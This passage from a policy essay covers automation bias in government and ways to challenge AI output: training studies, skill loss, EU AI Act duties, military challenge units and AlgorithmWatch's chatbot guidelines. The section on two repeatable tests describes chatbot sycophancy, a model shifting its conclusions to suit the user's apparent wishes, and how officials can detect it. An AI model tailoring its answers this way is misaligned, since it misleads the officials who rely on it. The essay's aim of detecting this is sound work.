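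Bengio and colleagues mention a related idea called reliance drills, in which organisations test employees for over-reliance on AI. An agency could insert a few planted errors into ordinary work without telling staff which cases contain them. This would show how people behave when they are busy, which a classroom cannot. A planted error would be dangerous if it reached a real decision, so someone would have to intercept every one that staff missed.

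### Evidence that training works

Warning people about automation bias seems to reduce some errors but not others. In their 2000 experiment with crews and individuals, Skitka and her colleagues taught some participants about the bias and the errors it causes. Those participants followed fewer of the automated aid's wrong directives but were no better at noticing events it had failed to flag.

Seeing a machine make mistakes may prepare officials better than being warned about them. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey reported an experiment in which 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Some participants saw the aid make mistakes during training, while others were only told that it could. Those who had seen mistakes checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. The experiment supports planting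 errors in training exercises, but it was too small to give a reliable estimate of the benefit.

The evidence for making people answer first is less clear. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several ways of forcing people to think, including this one, in a 2021 experiment with 199 participants. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing people only an AI's recommendation and its explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

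In a 2022 experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists examined images with help from an AI. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right, so their reliance on it was lower but not better calibrated. *From Tool to Teammate* found no significant difference between clinicians who answered before the chatbot and those who answered after it. Even if recording a first answer does not improve officials' reliance on AI, it is still worth doing in an exercise to measure that reliance.

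Longer training has not eliminated the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Each diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. Doctors who received correct advice throughout scored 85 per cent on average, while those who received deliberate errors in three cases scored 73 per cent. The trial included no untrained doctors, who might have done even worse, so it shows only that 20 hours of training were not enough to protect people fully, even in their own field.

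Training can also make people overconfident. An analyst who has passed a course may overestimate her ability to spot errors, or check less because she thinks she knows the system's weaknesses. In Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment, people with a little knowledge of AI followed its advice more often than novices did, which is consistent with this worry. Refresher courses might help, particularly after the model changes, but managers would have to release staff from urgent work to attend them.

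All these experiments tested people over short periods, and none tracked public officials after they returned to work. The findings give governments good reason to try exercises with planted errors and measure the results, but not to assume that a course has solved the problem.

### Skills that fade

An official who learns to question a model today may be unable to do so in five years if she stops practising the work it does for her. The study of tumour detection mentioned in the first section suggests how quickly this might happen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study was not randomised,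 so other changes during those months may explain part of the fall.

Vladimír Šucha, a former head of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, argued in Social Europe that institutions can lose skills faster than individuals. A person may notice that she has become dependent on a tool and stop, but a ministry saves money by continuing, and the manager who cuts the jobs will probably have left by the time the ministry needs the lost skills. Junior posts tend to go first because their output is the easiest for AI to match, but junior staff would have become the experienced advisers. The usual performance measures don't detect the loss, because the briefs still arrive on time.

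Šucha cites a British government trial in which an AI assistant saved 20,000 civil servants about 26 minutes a day each, or nearly two weeks a year. He accepts that such gains are real. He proposes periodically testing what staff can do without the system and recording a "dependency index", the gap between their assisted and unassisted performance. Airlines have pilots keep practising flying by hand for similar reasons.

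The gap alone could mislead, because it also grows when the software improves.

| Average test score | At the start | Later, with better software | Later, with weaker staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the system | 70 | 70 | 60 |
| With the system | 80 | 92 | 82 |
| Gap | 10 | 22 | 22 |

The index is 22 in both later cases, but only the second involves a loss of skill. A ministry should therefore publish the unassisted score as well. Losing junior staff could raise the average unassisted score while leaving nobody to replace those who retire, so the ministry would also need to track how many people can do the work unaided and how many are learning to.

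No index will capture everything Šucha wants to protect, because in his account much of an institution's judgment is knowledge that people share but cannot fully state, such as which argument will persuade a particular minister. Tests without AI also have a drawback. Bengio and colleagues point out that people delegate work to AI because it is convenient, so making them work without it can sacrifice some of the benefit. Some skills may not be worth preserving, so a ministry could begin with the skills it would need to detect a serious error or keep working if the system failed.

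Šucha also wants institutions to decide in advance which judgments AI must not replace. He considers it safe to use AI to screen sources, sort incoming material and make forecasts that staff check daily, but not to draft the options in a ministerial brief. The distinction is useful, but sorting is less safe than he suggests because it also affects which questions officials think to ask.

### The EU's duty to train

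Since February 2025, Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act has imposed a duty concerning AI literacy, the knowledge people need to use AI systems sensibly. In its original form, the article required organisations that supply or use AI systems, including public authorities, to take measures to ensure "to their best extent" that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, considering employees' existing knowledge and the setting in which they used the system.

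The EU has since softened this duty through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) records its publication on 24 July 2026, and the package came into force three days later. Tech Jack Solutions reported in May, when the text was still provisional, that organisations would have to "take measures to support" AI literacy instead of ensuring it. If the final rule has similar wording, organisations would have less responsibility for what their staff learn.

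The change could encourage ministries to offer only a short online course. However, Muñoz-Gallego (2026), in *Artículo 4 del Reglamento Europeo de Inteligencia Artificial*, reports that Brussels has also said that no course or certificate is enough by itself to guarantee compliance. A ministry that wanted better evidence could keep the results of exercises like the one above, though the original Article 4 did not require it to test whether staff could spot a wrong output.

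The Act also does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which are among the settings where over-reliance could do the most damage. Its training duty therefore does not cover most targeting staff and intelligence analysts. A fixed calculation such as Robodebt's probably would not count as AI under the Act, in which case Article 4 would not have required anyone to train the officials who ran it.

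## Permission to challenge: from the Iraq Inquiry to proposals for AI

An official who recognises a doubtful output still needs someone to act on her doubts. Many organisations handle such doubts through a challenge function, which is a role, unit or procedure for questioning the organisation's assumptions and conclusions. Britain's Ministry of Defence wrote unusually detailed rules for challenge after the Iraq war. The mistakes behind that war were human, but officials could apply the same rules to machine-generated assumptions.

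### The hypothesis nobody examined

The Iraq Inquiry, chaired by the former civil servant Sir John Chilcot, reported in July 2016 on Britain's part in the war. Before the March 2003 invasion, ministers and the Joint Intelligence Committee, which approves intelligence assessments for them, shared what the inquiry called an "ingrained belief" that Saddam Hussein had kept chemical and biological weapons and was hiding them. The inquiry found that neither the committee nor policymakers had ever examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had such weapons.

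The belief that Iraq had banned weapons was very hard to disprove. Finding weapons would have confirmed it, but officials took Iraq's denials as more deception. When inspectors found little, the government questioned their ability to investigate. Analysts relied too heavily on Iraq's past behaviour and did not consider whether Saddam had changed course under threat of invasion. The inquiry concluded that the Joint Intelligence Committee should have formally reassessed its judgments after Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, reported on 14 February 2003, or at the latest after his report of 7 March.

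Doubt was possible at the time. Robin Cook, who resigned from the cabinet on 17 March, told Parliament that Iraq probably had no weapons of mass destruction in the usual sense of a device that could strike a city, though even he thought it probably had chemical munitions for the battlefield. The Institute for Government notes that experts in the Defence Intelligence Staff had no opportunity to challenge intelligence, and that nobody told the committee this. According to *Good faith and (dis)honest mistakes?*, a study of the inquiry, Prime Minister Tony Blair avoided cabinet meetings where colleagues could have challenged his argument, and few were willing to challenge it when the cabinet did meet.

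Better protection for objectors might have helped the defence experts, who had doubts. It would have done little about the missing hypothesis, because hardly anyone was proposing it. Similarly, in the invented case of the closed port, the analyst never thought of a chemical leak. To catch such omissions, someone has to have the job of asking what else could explain the evidence.

### Who may object, and how

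The government's response included the Ministry of Defence's *The Good Operation* (2018), a handbook for officials who plan military operations. The ministry concluded from the inquiry that government had a "propensity for 'groupthink'", which it blamed on a lack of challenge and diversity of thought. The handbook contains ten questions to ask about any operation, including whether anyone has exposed its assumptions to outside challenge. It also lists warning signs, such as planning that seems to rest on a best-case scenario, or an obvious problem that no one is questioning.

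The handbook allows people of any rank to challenge, and it gives staff a duty to offer challenge and to invite it. A reasonable challenge addresses the issue rather than the person, and is meant to explore alternatives, not to prove someone wrong. The ministry's guide includes advice for both those who challenge and those who are challenged.

| | Person offering the challenge | Person receiving it |
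|---|---|---|
| Manner | Be courteous and professional | Don't take it personally or belittle the view |
| Content | Explain the reasoning, give evidence and be concise | Let people set out their view in full, and don't expect an immediate solution |
| Timing | Raise it before changing course becomes too hard | Make room for challenge in ordinary business |
| Outcome | Accept the decision once the challenge has had a hearing | Explain any refusal, with evidence when necessary |
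| Afterwards | Turn to whistleblowing only over failures of regularity or propriety | Never sideline the challenger |

The guide's most useful rule is that a manager who rejects a challenge must explain why. Having to write down a reason may make her notice that she doesn't have one. But the guide sets no deadline for a reply and names nobody a challenger can turn to if ignored. Whistleblowing would not normally cover an honest but badly mistaken assumption, like the one about Iraq's weapons, because it is meant for failures of regularity and propriety, which are roughly breaches of the law or of proper standards of conduct.

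The advice on timing also has a drawback. The ministry suggests that a private conversation or small meeting may suit a challenge better than a large meeting where people are taking positions. This spares everyone embarrassment, but colleagues with the same doubt never learn that someone shares it. Arthur Schlesinger objected privately to the Bay of Pigs plan, and the meetings went on as if nobody disagreed. Good manners don't guarantee a hearing either. Colleen Taylor followed most of this advice at the Australian welfare department, without success.

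### The Office of Net Assessment and Challenge

In January 2022 the Ministry of Defence added a permanent unit, the Secretary of State's Office of Net Assessment and Challenge (SONAC). Net assessment means comparing a country's strengths and weaknesses with those of its rivals over the long term. For challenge, the office uses wargames and red teams (groups that attack a plan or assessment from an independent standpoint). Policy Exchange's *The MoD's newly independent 'net assessment' capability can make a huge difference* (2022) welcomed the office's direct line to the Defence Secretary, though the think tank had itself proposed such a unit.

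According to the Modern Civil Service blog's *Skills* (2023), staff had run almost 40 formal red-team exercises in two and a half years, or about one every three weeks. They ran some of these quickly to support decisions on Ukraine. The period began before the office formally opened, so the count must include earlier work. About 25 core staff also ran a scheme that let colleagues across defence submit papers disputing current thinking, and they joined the Foreign Office in paying for a training pack.

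These figures measure only activity. The blog concedes that challenge "is not always successful" but doesn't name a decision that changed because of it. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a red team's best work may concern a plan that the public never hears about. But the ministry could publish how many exercises led to a change without describing the plans.

In the Ministry of Defence's *Call for submissions to shape the next Defence Command Paper* (2023), the office also invited outsiders to challenge every aspect of defence, but asked for a feasible, deliverable and cost-effective solution to each problem. The handbook had told managers not to expect a ready solution from a challenger. This was sensible advice because someone may know that an estimate is wrong without knowing what should replace it.

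Its first director, Rob Johnson, gave evidence to the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee for *Defence concepts and capabilities* (2022). He said that officials must challenge assumptions and not be complacent, and that the government's 2021 review of foreign and defence policy was broadly sound. In July 2024, after leaving the post, he told the Financial Times that Britain's armed forces were not prepared for a conflict of any scale. He may have been just as blunt while he held the job, but in private, where the Defence Secretary would want to hear such criticism, so outsiders can't use the director's public statements to judge the office's independence.

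Pollard (2025), a minister, told Parliament in a written answer, *Ministry of Defence*, that the government had no plans to abolish the office, which then had about 30 staff. Malcolm Chalmers, the Defence Secretary's new strategic adviser, would set its tasks but not manage its staff. In a second answer, Pollard said Chalmers would not directly replace the director but would have many of the same responsibilities. Those assurances are now more than a year old, and Thomas (2026), in *Former Para appointed new UK Defence Secretary*, reports that Dan Jarvis took over the ministry in June 2026. Because the office draws its authority from the Defence Secretary, it has to win the support of each new one.

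Air Vice-Marshal Phil Lester (2026), in *Give Process a Chance*, calls SONAC a useful attempt to bring stronger strategic thinking into defence, but says it could not by itself fix the ministry's deeper problems, such as fragmented responsibility and slow decisions. He supports the wider reforms that followed, so he has some reason to stress the office's limits, but his point is sensible. Even if a red team exposes a bad assumption, a department may do nothing about it when nobody clearly owns the decision.

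### Turning challenge on machine output

Officials could use the same methods on machine recommendations. A team would treat the software's output as one analyst's view, which others must corroborate and can rebut. Leaders would make clear that they wanted staff to question it, and a red team would attack it before any major decision. An audit trail would record who used the system at each stage. Other agencies, and sometimes allies, would compare the result with their own.

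Treating a model's output as one analyst's view is better than treating it as the starting point, though the same model may already have influenced everyone's notes. Comparing software to a colleague can also backfire, because people may trust a machine more when it seems human. Presenting the output without a name or personality would be safer.

Micah Zenko, who studied red teams in government and business for his book *Red Team* (2015), says the boss must want the exercise and be willing to act on bad news. Staff can judge whether a leader's stated support is real by whether a challenge ever delays or changes a decision. Zenko also warns against running red teams too often, since constant attack disrupts work and wears people down. A ministry that uses a model for thousands of routine tasks would have to save red teams for the few outputs that matter most, or for the system's general design.

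The red team's position in the organisation also matters. A team in an obscure part of it has no influence, while one that works too closely with the people it examines may come to share their assumptions. British practice partly guards against this, because Defence Intelligence gives SONAC, which challenges others' analysis, information that may rebut SONAC's own papers.

Checks between allies are less reliable than they sound. On 18 March 2003 Blair told Parliament that "no serious intelligence service anywhere in the world" believed Iraq's denials. He used this agreement to argue for war, but it was much weaker evidence if the services had relied on similar assumptions and sources. Allies who use similar AI models could agree for equally poor reasons. Allies who trust the software less would be more useful, because they would slow a joint decision and ask for other evidence. In a real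 emergency, however, that delay could be harmful.

### When the challengers are wrong

Permission to dissent does not make dissenters right. In 1976 the CIA let outside experts write a competing assessment of the Soviet Union from the same intelligence as its own analysts. The historian Richard Pipes led the best-known group, called Team B, whose members already took a darker view of Soviet intentions than the agency did. The CIA then revised its estimates. In *Team B: The Trillion-Dollar Experiment* (1993), Anne Cahn, a former arms-control official, compared the group's claims with what later became known. Team B had expected perhaps 500 Soviet Backfire bombers by early 1984, but there were 235. When it found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines, it suggested that American intelligence might have missed one, and the same reasoning later misled people about Iraq.

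Other outsiders have improved on the CIA's work. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, an older American counterpart to SONAC, rejected the agency's estimate of how much of the Soviet economy went on defence, and that estimate proved too low.

The Office of Special Plans is a clearer case of political dissent. The Pentagon set it up in 2002 under Douglas Feith, its head of policy, as the administration prepared for war with Iraq. Feith's wider staff produced their own account of the intelligence, including claims of close ties between Iraq and al-Qaeda. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee reported in January 2003 that there was no intelligence of current cooperation between the two. Feith later argued that it was healthy to criticise the CIA's intelligence, while Senator Carl Levin accused Feith's staff of manipulating intelligence to support the administration's policy. In 2007 the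 Pentagon's inspector general found that the staff had acted legally but inappropriately by giving senior leaders alternative assessments without clearly showing how these differed from the intelligence agencies' consensus.

Team B and Feith's staff both challenged official analysts, but leaned towards the answer their backers preferred. A minister could do the same with software, by calling in a red team to discredit an accurate forecast of what a favourite policy will cost. To guard against this, someone other than the minister should help choose the team, and the people responsible for the original assessment should be able to reply before a decision is made. A red team should also spend some of its time on conclusions the minister likes.

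### Assigned and sincere dissent

Many organisations appoint a devil's advocate, someone who argues against the preferred view whether or not she agrees with the arguments. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether this works as well as real disagreement. In an experiment she published with Keith Brown and John Rogers in 2001, groups discussed a problem with either a sincere dissenter or one of three versions of a devil's advocate. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any version of the advocate. In a related study that year, Nemeth and her colleagues found that a devil's advocate tended to make people think of more reasons for their original view.

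One likely explanation is that people feel less need to reconsider when they know an opponent is playing a part. The advocate may also let a group feel that it has considered the opposing view. However, both studies measured the ideas people produced in short discussions, not whether an organisation made better decisions.

In 2002, Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey ran an experiment with 201 employees and managers from businesses and public organisations. In some groups of three, everyone had preferred the same option beforehand, while in others one member had preferred a different option. The researchers also told some groups to use a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their choice.

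An assigned opponent can still be better than none. David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan found in 1986 that groups using devil's advocacy made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus, though the consensus groups were happier with the process and with one another. Pfaff's proposal to require dissent in intelligence analysis therefore has some support, but agencies would do better to find people who already disagree. If everyone records an answer before seeing the model's, the chair can ask someone whose answer differed from the model's to speak first, and appoint an advocate only if nobody's did.

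### What an objector needs

Chilcot told MPs in November 2016 that senior officials should "insist on their right to be heard" and to record their advice (Foster, 2016, *Iraq inquiry chair Sir John Chilcot calls on senior civil servants*). This is good advice for a permanent secretary, but courage is not enough for a junior official who depends on her manager for her next posting.

An official who challenges an analysis needs access to the evidence behind it. In September 2002, Brian Jones, who led the Defence Intelligence Staff's experts on chemical and biological weapons, objected in writing that the government's forthcoming dossier on Iraq was too certain. His superiors told him that a new report removed the doubt, but that it was too secret for his team to see. The intelligence service withdrew the report in July 2003 because its source was unreliable, and in 2004 the Butler Review, an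 official inquiry into the intelligence, concluded that the experts should have seen it. An official is in a similar position if she wants to dispute a risk score whose weights are secret, or a model's summary of documents she cannot see.

A caseworker also needs time to make a challenge, and a manager can deny her that time without forbidding challenges. If she has six minutes per file and a challenge takes an hour, each challenge uses the time allotted to ten files. Unless her manager counts that hour as work, she will look slow in her performance figures. When a military decision is urgent, there may not be an hour to spare, so the challenge has to come earlier, when commanders decide what the system may recommend and how much confidence they require.

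Protection from reprisal is harder to guarantee. Since 1971 American diplomats have had a Dissent Channel for sending objections to the State Department's leaders. Its rules forbid retaliation and promise a substantive reply, normally within 30 to 60 working days. In January 2017 about 1,000 diplomats used it to oppose President Trump's ban on travel from seven mainly Muslim countries. The White House press secretary responded that they should "either get with the program or they can go". The rules had not changed, but his response would have signalled to anyone considering a dissent that it carried a risk.

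The Dissent Channel improves on *The Good Operation* in one way, by making a particular office responsible for answering. A ministry could copy this for machine output by naming the person who must reply to a challenge, and by suspending the recommendation in the meantime wherever delay would do no serious harm. Otherwise the software's answer stands while the objection is pending, as it did for years while the Robodebt department kept raising debts.

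### A second AI as challenger

Several researchers and officers have proposed using a second AI system to challenge the analysis, because software has no career to protect. In *The Case for Engineering an AI Partner for Intellectual Honesty* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), the retired US Army officers Forrest Woolley and Richard McConnell call for a "Chief Skeptic". It would make leaders compare each piece of evidence with several competing explanations and attach probabilities to vague claims. They argue that it would have dismantled the case that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction by raising the possibility that Saddam was bluffing.

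That is easier to claim in hindsight. The system would have worked from the same faulty intelligence, and leaders could have ignored its objection as they ignored others. Woolley and McConnell also suggest that a demand for the probability of failure would have made it almost impossible to defend launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. But the physicist Richard Feynman, who helped to investigate the disaster, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Asking for a probability therefore helps only if someone also checks how it was estimated.

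The US intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, has a more modest project. Its REASON programme (Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online) aims to build software that would suggest evidence an analyst had overlooked in her draft and point out strengths and weaknesses in her reasoning. The analyst would decide what to change. IARPA's public descriptions give the programme's aims but no results.

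In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had two copies of a language model argue for different answers to questions about a text that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without one. Both debaters were the same model, so a model can produce useful objections to an answer when someone assigns it the other side. But the judges chose between two listed answers, one of which was correct. In the port case, a debate between "trade dispute" and "naval exercise" would not have revealed the leak.

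In 2023, Chun-Wei Chiang, Zhuoran Lu, Zhuoyan Li and Ming Yin asked individuals and groups to predict, with an AI's help, whether defendants would reoffend. Groups relied on the AI more than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, which suggests that ministries may not be able to rely on meetings to correct the software. The next year, the researchers added a devil's advocate powered by a language model. Versions differed in whether they argued against the AI's recommendation or the majority's opinion, and in whether they could hold a conversation. The researchers found signs that reliance on the AI was better calibrated when the advocate argued against the AI's recommendation. Participants generally felt that the advocate added little to their workload.

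An AI may also make a meeting easier for its most junior member. In 2025 Soohwan Lee and colleagues tested an AI devil's advocate with 48 people in 12 groups, each with three senior members and one junior. Participants, especially those in the minority, were more satisfied with both the discussion and its outcome when the AI offered counterarguments. Greater satisfaction does not mean the groups' decisions were more accurate, and nobody's career was at stake. Still, a junior official may find it easier to support an objection than to raise one.

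The main objection to using a second model is that it may share the first one's errors, as the comparison of more than 350 models suggested. Suppose two models each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions and each gets 10 wrong. The second model's answer counts as a challenge whenever it differs from the first's.

| | Errors independent | Six errors in common |
|---|---|---|
| Objections raised | 18 | 8 |
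| Objections that are right | 9 | 4 |
| First model's errors that nobody flags | 1 | 6 |
| Chance that an agreed answer is wrong | 1.2% | 6.5% |

In both columns, half of the objections are right, so an official who checked only the objections would not notice the difference. She might prefer the second arrangement, because the models disagree less and she would have fewer objections to check. But the second arrangement leaves six of the first model's ten errors unflagged, and it makes agreement between the models much weaker evidence that an answer is right.

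Before relying on a challenger, a ministry could test it on drafts containing the first model's past mistakes, which a similar model is most likely to repeat. It should count how many mistakes the challenger flags and how many of those officials then correct. The test should also include accurate drafts, because staff will soon ignore a challenger that objects to everything.

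## Recording the challenge: AlgorithmWatch's guidelines and the law on human oversight

A finished brief rarely shows whether anyone questioned the chatbot's draft. The housing ministry official who corrected a date and softened a sentence could truthfully tell her manager that she had reviewed the text, and so could a colleague who had spent an hour looking for a fifth option. Both reviews would count as equally good under most official guidance on AI.

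Britain's AI Playbook requires officials to "review and validate AI outputs", and Germany's federal guidelines call for human oversight and traceable results. AlgorithmWatch found that such documents seldom explain how to detect a slant that a fact-check would miss, though the German guidelines recommend trying several prompts. An official who skims a draft and approves it has technically kept a "human in the loop". Labelling the draft as AI-assisted helps little if the next reader doesn't know how to respond to the label.

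Helming and Marsh published *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers* for AlgorithmWatch in June 2026 to fill this gap. It offers guidelines for politicians, advisers and officials who use chatbots to inform decisions.

### Three principles and seven steps

Two of the principles apply to individual staff, who should treat every output as a first draft that reflects "choices you didn't make" and show how they challenged or accepted those choices. The third applies to the organisation, which should have staff learn about AI together by recording and discussing their experience. Seven steps put the principles into practice.

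1. The official decides whether the use is in scope. It is if the output could affect the goal, whose interests count most, the account of causes and effects, the options considered, or the case for a recommendation. Copying figures from documents into a table would normally be out of scope.
2. The team names one owner, who does the work and answers for what she accepts from the chatbot, and another person to check it.
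3. Both learn how a chatbot can narrow a question or steer a conclusion. The organisation supplies short guidance and examples, so that the method doesn't depend on a few skilled people.
4. The owner challenges the output by varying the prompts, and also by consulting experts, databases and ordinary literature searches.
5. She keeps a short record of what the chatbot contributed, what she accepted or doubted, and which other framings she explored.
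6. The checker reads the record alongside the output and sends the work back if the challenge was inadequate.
7. From time to time, the team reviews a sample of outputs and records together and updates its guidance.

Staff follow the first six steps once for each piece of work, not for each prompt. The record matters most because a ministry can calculate an override rate for risk scores but not for briefs. Helming and Marsh suggest that before clearing anything, a checker should at least see the prompts, the owner's checks and what changed as a result. A checker who can't point to an alternative framing or a rejected suggestion is probably rubber-stamping.

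### The traffic brief

The guidelines include an invented scene set in a transport department. The minister wants to reduce peak-hour congestion in city centres within five years while balancing the interests of different groups. Alex, who is fairly new to the subject, will write the brief, and a manager called Morgan will check it.

Before opening the chatbot, Alex uses the department's existing material to list the affected groups, their interests and the trade-offs between them, and sends the list to Morgan. If the brief later treats the problem differently, Morgan can ask whether the change came from Alex or the chatbot.

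Alex then asks for the best approach to reducing urban congestion. The chatbot recommends congestion pricing, charging people to drive in busy places at busy times, and estimates that this would cut peak traffic by 15 to 25 per cent. When Alex asks for an approach that limits costs for low-income commuters, it recommends expanding public transport. Sam, a junior colleague, notices that the first answer was based on reading "best" as "most efficient".

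Alex and Sam repeat the question for each group on the list, asking for several ranked solutions and the sources behind them. They also ask the chatbot which groups they have missed, and mark any they add as later additions. They shortlist the solutions that keep recurring and ask the chatbot to criticise the shortlist from the viewpoint of small business owners, then of commuters. They send the most important claims, including the 15 to 25 per cent figure, to the department's analysts.

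Morgan likes the record but objects that the chatbot may have had too much influence on the initial shortlist. Alex suggests taking the proposals to an upcoming expert roundtable for criticism. Morgan prefers to ask the experts for their own proposals first, to find out what the department has missed. Morgan also notices from the list of sources that the proposals rest on international data, and asks for evidence about the country's own cities.

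Morgan's objection is a good one, and Alex could have prevented the problem. Alex listed interests and trade-offs beforehand but no solutions, so the first written solutions came from the chatbot. A solution that recurs across a dozen prompts may also be one the model tends to produce whatever the question. A short record of the brief, with details added here for illustration, shows the gap.

| | Before the chatbot | Added afterwards | Decision |
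|---|---|---|---|
| Groups affected | Commuters, residents, bus operators | Small shops | Accepted, after checking the department's own survey |
| Trade-offs | Speed against cost to drivers | Revenue against fairness | Accepted |
| Solutions | None | Congestion pricing, more public transport | Shortlisted, but with nothing earlier to compare |

In the final part of the scene, the team reviews six traffic briefs from the past quarter. Congestion pricing usually comes first in the chatbot's answers, sometimes even when the prompt mentions fairness, while retailers and disability groups appear only when someone asks about them. Someone checking a single brief would probably have missed this pattern. The team adds a list of groups to its guidance. The department and the findings are fictional, so they show what a review could find but are not evidence about real chatbots.

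### Two tests to repeat

The guidelines describe two checks briefly enough to fit in a table. The swap test looks for sycophancy, a model's tendency to adapt its conclusions to what the user seems to want. A careful version would go like this:

1. Write the prompt as usual and save the answer.
2. Open a new conversation and change one thing, such as the audience or the concern it mentions. Leave every other word alone.
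3. Compare the recommendation, the trade-offs and the factual claims.
4. Repeat both versions several times.

Repeating the question is an addition to the guidelines, needed because chatbots can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a model recommends congestion pricing in 80 per cent of its answers, regardless of the audience. If an official asks once for each of two audiences, there is a 32 per cent chance (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) that only one answer will recommend pricing, which would suggest a bias that isn't there. If she asks five times for each audience and compares the majority answers, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 11 per cent.

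A real difference isn't always a fault either. Alex's question about low-income commuters changed the goal, so the recommendation could reasonably change too. It would be more worrying if the estimated effect of congestion pricing on traffic depended on which minister would read the brief.

In the source-label test, the official asks the model to rate an argument without naming its source. She then pastes the same text into new conversations, attributing it to a motoring association in one and an environmental charity in another, and compares the ratings. She uses separate conversations so that the model can't see its earlier ratings, as it could in Loi's first tests. Finally, she removes the label and asks what evidence she would need to accept the claim. This may be the most useful part of the test, because it gives her something to look for. For the claim about congestion pricing, she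 might want traffic counts from before and after it was introduced in cities like her own.

Helming and Marsh also recommend comparing prompts when several colleagues have used chatbots and reached similar conclusions. They advise treating the similarity as "shared influence", not consensus.

### What the method costs

Suppose Alex's list has eight groups. Asking for solutions for each group and then for criticism from each produces 16 answers, and a swap test with five runs of each version adds ten more. At three minutes per answer, reading all 26 takes 78 minutes, not counting the time needed to check sources or consult experts. The official in the housing ministry, who had until four o'clock, might well have skipped most of it. Under the guidelines, managers should plan time for the checks even when staff are under pressure. A department that can't spare that much time for every brief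 could reserve the full method for the most important ones.

Another danger is that officials complete the record as a formality. AlgorithmWatch acknowledges that the effect of documentation on behaviour depends on whether people use the records. An official in a hurry could run three prompts whose answers she intends to ignore, or have the chatbot write the record. The owner also chooses what goes into the record, so the checker sees only the challenges she reports.

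Keeping the machine's original draft would help with this. Hopkins, a British public-sector practitioner, argues in *When AI writes the first draft, public bodies still own the record* that staff often correct AI drafts without leaving a trace, so an organisation can't distinguish a reliable tool from one whose mistakes careful employees keep fixing. He wants organisations to preserve the source material and the unedited draft for records that may affect someone's rights, services or benefits. Staff would also log serious corrections as "near misses", so managers could count how often people had to restore missing context or rewrite a conclusion. He gives no figures for how common untraced corrections are, but a ministry that kept its drafts could measure this itself.

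Even with a good record, a checker who asks the same chatbot whether the brief is balanced may miss what the chatbot missed. In the scene, Sam similarly suggests an initial check of the key claims with the chatbot or with several different ones. That is a reasonable first step, but Morgan's questions to the experts are a stronger check because the experts are free to ignore the chatbot's framing.

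Helming and Marsh report no trial showing that their method improves decisions. Research on its individual parts gives mixed support. Naming an owner may do little on its own, since the pilots in the simulator study by Mosier and her colleagues did no better when the experimenters made them accountable. Writing down a first view made the veterinary radiologists less reliant on AI but didn't improve their calibration. But those experiments concerned tasks with right answers, and the guidelines are mainly about framing. A ministry could test the guidelines by assigning briefs at random to the seven steps or to ordinary review. Experts who didn't know which review a brief had received would count the important groups and options missing from it, and the ministry would compare how long the two kinds of review took.

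### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The guidelines are voluntary, and AlgorithmWatch accepts that without legal requirements they may reach only the most diligent decision-makers. European law addresses automation bias by name, but only for a limited set of systems.

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers are the companies or public bodies that develop a system or have it developed. They must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, "remain aware" of the possible tendency to over-rely on that output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a distance, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, except where the law considers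 this disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum.

Awareness of automation bias is a weak remedy, since warnings prevented only some of the errors in Skitka's experiment with crews. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and they question how anyone would enforce a duty to enable awareness. A provider can put a warning on the screen but doesn't control a caseworker's targets or whether her manager welcomes objections.

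Article 14 also does not yet apply to the uses most relevant to government. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act, including some in policing, hiring and public benefits. It also settled the wording of the AI literacy duty, which requires employers to support their staff's learning but not to guarantee any particular level. Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

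A chatbot intended only to draft policy briefs would normally fall outside Article 14, because advising a minister is not on the list. The nearest entries concern courts and elections. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives software that drafts court judgments as an example, and EPD's *Intentionality Unlocked* quotes the entry on systems meant to influence an election or referendum.

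General-purpose chatbots might be covered by another route. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) warns that a disclaimer in the terms of service may not be enough to avoid this classification. A commercial chatbot could therefore become high-risk because its provider also promotes it for recruitment, and the ministry would then receive a product designed to meet Article 14. The guidelines are not binding, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

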